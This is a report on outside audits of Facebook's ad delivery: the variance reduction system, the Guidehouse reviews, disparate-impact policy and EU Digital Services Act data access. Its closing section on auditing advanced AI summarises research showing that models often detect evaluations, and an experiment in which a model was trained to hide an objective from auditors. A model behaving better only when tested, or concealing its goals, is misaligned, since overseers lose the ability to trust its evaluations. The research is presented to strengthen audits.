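The weakest part of the evaluation is its baseline. Outsiders cannot see the impressions behind the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the VRS. This is partly circular, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. If the system had pushed all of them towards the wrong audience mix, the test would not have detected it.

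The team could partly check the baseline against Facebook's estimates of how many people on the lists it had matched to accounts. Those estimates implied an audience that was 43% Black and 57% white. The ads with the VRS sent an average of 42% of their impressions to Black users and 58% to white users. A large error in the baseline therefore seems unlikely, although matched accounts do not show how many ads each person sees. The findings on reach and cost do not depend on the baseline.

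The researchers targeted the two copies of each ad at separate random samples of voters so that the copies would not bid against each other. This meant competition from other advertisers could have differed between the copies. Ali's design avoided that problem by using the same audience for both. The researchers also did not repeat the race tests with the regions swapped. Because the study used small ads, it could not measure how the VRS affected large campaigns, where the gap in the targets matters most. Aleksandra Korolova worked on both this study and the 2019 audit, so the two research teams were not entirely separate.

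Meta defends the VRS by pointing to its compliance with the agreed standards, which Austin (2023), then the company's vice president of civil rights, said the reviewer had confirmed. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin added that methods for fair advertising were still developing and that Meta could not wait for consensus before acting. These statements predate the 2025 study and do not address reach or cost. The study supports Meta's claim that the system brought audiences closer to the agreed baseline for housing ads.

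### One proxy corrects another

The VRS added a measure of demographic balance to the auction's predicted clicks, but balance in impressions is only a proxy for people's access to homes. An engineer can improve that balance by showing an ad to more women, showing it to the same woman again, or showing it to fewer men.

The metric did not include the number of people who saw the ad, and that number fell by about 10%. This fits the general warning about features an objective omits, but the experiments do not show that the VRS exploited the metric. A simpler explanation is that it paid more to win users the ad would otherwise have lost, which left less of the budget for everyone else. The drop is also far from the collapse that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts if optimization continues long enough.

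The loss was also avoidable. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and most advertisers do not know the race of the people they target. But Meta could split budgets for them, using the estimates it already makes for the VRS.

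The researchers recommend measuring variance by reach, setting separate targets for small and large ads, and requiring that total impressions not fall, none of which the settlement included. Even with these changes, the metric would not account for what users want, a fault that Ebadolahi also lists. For example, a woman looking for a flat would count the same as a woman who has just bought a house.

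### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension, so Meta's legal duty to run the VRS has probably lapsed. It is unclear whether the company still uses the system. The last compliance report listed on the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*, is from late 2024. In that report, the fifth, the reviewer Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the targets for May to August of that year.

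The federal government has also turned against one of the legal theories behind the case. Corridor News reported that the complaint accused Meta partly of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act. But President Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Harrold, *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) now prioritizes claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

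In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its rules on disparate impact in housing. The proposal was not yet final in late April, when Lehman (2026) wrote in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that it would leave courts to decide without HUD's guidance when disparate impact claims can succeed. It is unclear whether HUD has since adopted the proposal. An agency rule cannot overturn the Supreme Court's decision, so private plaintiffs could still sue.

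The change matters for audits like Ali's because they measure effects, not intent. The 2022 complaint also alleged that Meta's algorithms used data on race and sex directly, as the Justice Department noted when it announced the targets. An outside audit cannot establish such direct use without access to the company's data or code.

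## What do the audits show about outside auditing and data-access rules?

Ali and his colleagues needed only the tools that Facebook sells to any advertiser to show that the platform itself could skew an audience, but they could not answer many other questions about ad delivery with those tools.

### What an advertiser account can establish

Paired ads can establish cause and effect regardless of how the ad delivery software works. Ali's team did not need Facebook's permission to run them, and other researchers can reuse the method, as Imana and colleagues have done.

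The experiments show how delivery affected the researchers' own ads. To study how Facebook delivers real employers' ads, outsiders need some way to see them, such as the 2023 panel. According to Ali, the share of ads that were for opportunities such as jobs and education was 3.8 percentage points higher for Black participants than for white participants. But advertisers had targeted these ads much more narrowly than neutral ones, with a median audience of 36.8 million people compared with 117.9 million. The result therefore combines the effects of advertisers' choices and Facebook's, and it does not show which jobs or courses people were offered.

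Outsiders also cannot see why the model scores users as it does or which past clicks shaped its predictions. They cannot use test ads to work out how many people skewed delivery has harmed, because they would need to know how many real ads were affected, by how much, and how many qualified, interested people missed them.

Black-box tests can also depend on how the platform happens to process ads. In the test with invisible pictures, Facebook's software rejected fully transparent copies as duplicates, so Ali and colleagues used 98% transparency instead. The test worked only when they asked Facebook to maximize reach. When they asked for clicks, the software put the pictures on a white background and adjusted the contrast, which made them visible to people again. If Facebook had processed every ad that way, this experiment would have been impossible.

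The team also relied on Facebook's own reports of who saw each ad. They called for more openness about delivery algorithms and for statistics on the delivery of real housing, job and credit ads. They wrote that Facebook's existing transparency tools did not let researchers analyse the real-world effects of ad delivery.

### Two European decisions on job ads

Two European equality bodies have already found evidence from test ads persuasive. The campaign group Global Witness ran its own job ads on Facebook in several countries and, with local women's rights groups, filed complaints about the results. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights, an independent state watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025.

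Indirect discrimination is roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. A claimant doesn't have to prove intent or explain how an algorithm works, so evidence gathered from outside a company can do much to support a claim.

Neither decision forces Meta to change its system, because the Dutch institute's judgments are not legally binding and the French Defender can only make recommendations. Both decisions concern sex discrimination, so they do not address whether ad delivery in Europe is also skewed by race.

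### The reviewer that Meta paid

The 2022 settlement in the United States relied on a different kind of outsider, a firm called Guidehouse that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta gave Guidehouse a file covering each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, according to Imana and colleagues. For each ad, the file listed the impressions used to calculate the eligible and delivery ratios, along with Meta's own figure for the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from these numbers and checked whether enough ads met the targets.

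This procedure would catch an arithmetic mistake or a missed target, but probably not a wrong count of who saw an ad, because Guidehouse could not look inside Meta's systems and ran no ads of its own. The file also left out costs, so Guidehouse could not have found that the VRS made it more expensive to reach each person.

Guidehouse had figures on real housing ads that Ali's team lacked, but it could not run experiments with them. Imana and colleagues suggest that test ads could strengthen such a review. For example, a reviewer could buy an ad aimed at voters whose race appears in public records, then compare its own estimate of the audience with the numbers Meta supplied for that ad. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch had already called in 2023 for "adversarial audits" fully independent of Meta.

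### What the Digital Services Act provides

European law now gives outsiders more information about platforms. The *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram. Four of its articles are relevant to the gaps in Ali's evidence.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. These include risks from their algorithms (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The list of risks covers discrimination, and companies must consider how their systems select and present ads. A thorough assessment could therefore show how Meta delivers real job ads in Europe. But Meta does the assessment itself and can remove confidential information before publishing it. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act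 2026 Risk Reports*, found these reports so long and hard to follow that their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to search them.

Article 37 adds an independent audit every year, at the company's expense. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. Guidehouse, which was also paid by the company it reviewed, had nothing like this access. An auditor with these powers could check Meta's raw counts and examine why its model favours some users. However, the audit tests whether a company has met its duties under the DSA, which sets no limit on skew, so Meta could pass even if its job ads still went mostly to one sex.

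Article 39 requires a public, searchable archive of ads. The archive must show each ad's content, who paid for it, the main targeting choices and the total number of people reached, and must keep this information for a year after the ad last ran. Meta's archive also breaks down an ad's reach in the EU by age and gender. Anyone can therefore see whether a real job ad reached mostly men, which Ali could not do in 2019. But the article does not require companies to publish an ad's budget or the objective the advertiser chose. Without them, a researcher cannot tell how much of the skew in an ad's audience is due to its content.

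Article 40 of the DSA comes closest to what Ali's team asked for. It lets vetted researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures taken against them. A national regulator must first approve the researchers as independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. In July 2025, the European Commission published the procedure in a delegated act, a more detailed set of rules under the DSA. The act's examples of data that researchers might request include advertising prices and records of what individual users have seen.

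With enough of this data, a researcher could compare Facebook's predictions of how often men and women would click with how often they did, and count the eligible people who never saw a job ad. But a company can ask a regulator to change a data request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, and the predictions behind an ad auction are an obvious candidate for that objection.

Data on race would still be missing. European researchers have no public record like North Carolina's voter files, Meta's estimates of race rely on American data, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on racial origin. Article 40 cannot give researchers data that a company does not hold. It also covers only risks in the EU, so researchers cannot use it to get the delivery records of American housing ads. Even complete records would not show who would have applied for a job after seeing the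 ad.

No document appears to show that Ali's audits shaped the DSA. Ali's thesis mentions a presentation of the work at the European Parliament, but that presentation concerned a separate proposal on political advertising. The European Union later adopted a law on political advertising that covers ad delivery as well as targeting.

### How access has worked so far

Researchers could first apply for internal data under the new rules on October 29, 2025, as reported in Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Earlier that month, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to obtain even public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because of X's inadequate ad archive and its obstacles to researchers seeking public data. This was the Commission's first decision that a company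 had broken the DSA. That month, TikTok settled a separate case about its ad archive by making binding commitments to improve it.

In *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated November 30, 2026, the European Commission announced binding commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and handling users' complaints. The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on researchers' access to data, which is a separate part of the case.

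AlgorithmWatch already has vetted access under the new rules and is investigating whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. But *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organizational barriers. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, an account of a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026) calls Article 40 helpful but imperfect. No published study appears to have used vetted access to measure skew in job ads.

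The European Commission came closer to Ali's subject on December 3, 2026, when it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam ads, which had generated billions of impressions in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest the finding.

The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, improving scam-reporting tools and training human reviewers. In the thesis, Ali had argued that platforms should also stop optimizing the delivery of harmful ads that get past review. None of the Commission's examples specifically addresses how Facebook chooses the audience for a scam ad. In its finding, the Commission treats scam ads mainly as a problem of what Meta allows onto the platform, while Ali's 2023 study also examined who sees them.

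### Does the DSA reach chatbots?

The DSA covers at least part of ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must meet the extra duties by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT to search the web. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) interprets it as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational functions.

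OpenAI may still have to include ordinary conversations in its risk assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" of the search engine, but this is unsettled. They also note that OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT in Europe and will have to publish an archive of them. Auditors could use Ali's method on those ads almost unchanged, provided that OpenAI lets advertisers specify the audience and tells them who saw each ad.

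### Auditing advanced AI models

Much of what auditors want to know about advanced AI models has little to do with ads. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model and reading its answers is too weak a test. They want auditors to have white-box access, which lets them inspect and modify a model's internal workings. Auditors could then search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, study the model's components separately, and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

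Ali's work partly supports this argument, because black-box tests could not explain Facebook's predictions. But it shows that an outsider can get a reliable answer without inside access when the question is narrow enough. Ali's team knew which harm they were looking for, the system was already in use, and they could count the people each ad reached.

If two ads each reach 1,000 people, and one audience is 65% male and the other 50%, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gap is about seven times its standard error, treating each person as an independent draw. But if an AI model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, an auditor who samples 10,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, even though a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about a thousand of them daily. Some of the behaviour that worries AI developers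 may also appear only in future models or in situations that haven't arisen yet.

An audit can also mislead if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Ali's team had less reason to worry about this because their test ads were ordinary paid ads that led to real websites.

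*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, gives some direct evidence on the value of access. They trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to settle this, and because the fourth lacked both kinds of access, the result does not show which mattered more. Still, it supports Casper's view in cases where auditors do not know in advance what they are looking for.

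Auditors who need more access usually depend more on the company. Ali could buy ads without asking anyone, but an auditor inspecting an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes grading audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest of its four levels is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

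From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, to undergo independent audits every year. It is the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published in July 2026. The law will require these audits regularly, as the DSA does, whereas Ali's audits depended on researchers choosing to investigate. But the Guidehouse reviews were also regular, and they could confirm little beyond Meta's arithmetic. The Illinois audits will reveal more only if auditors can run their own tests and check the records behind a developer's claims.
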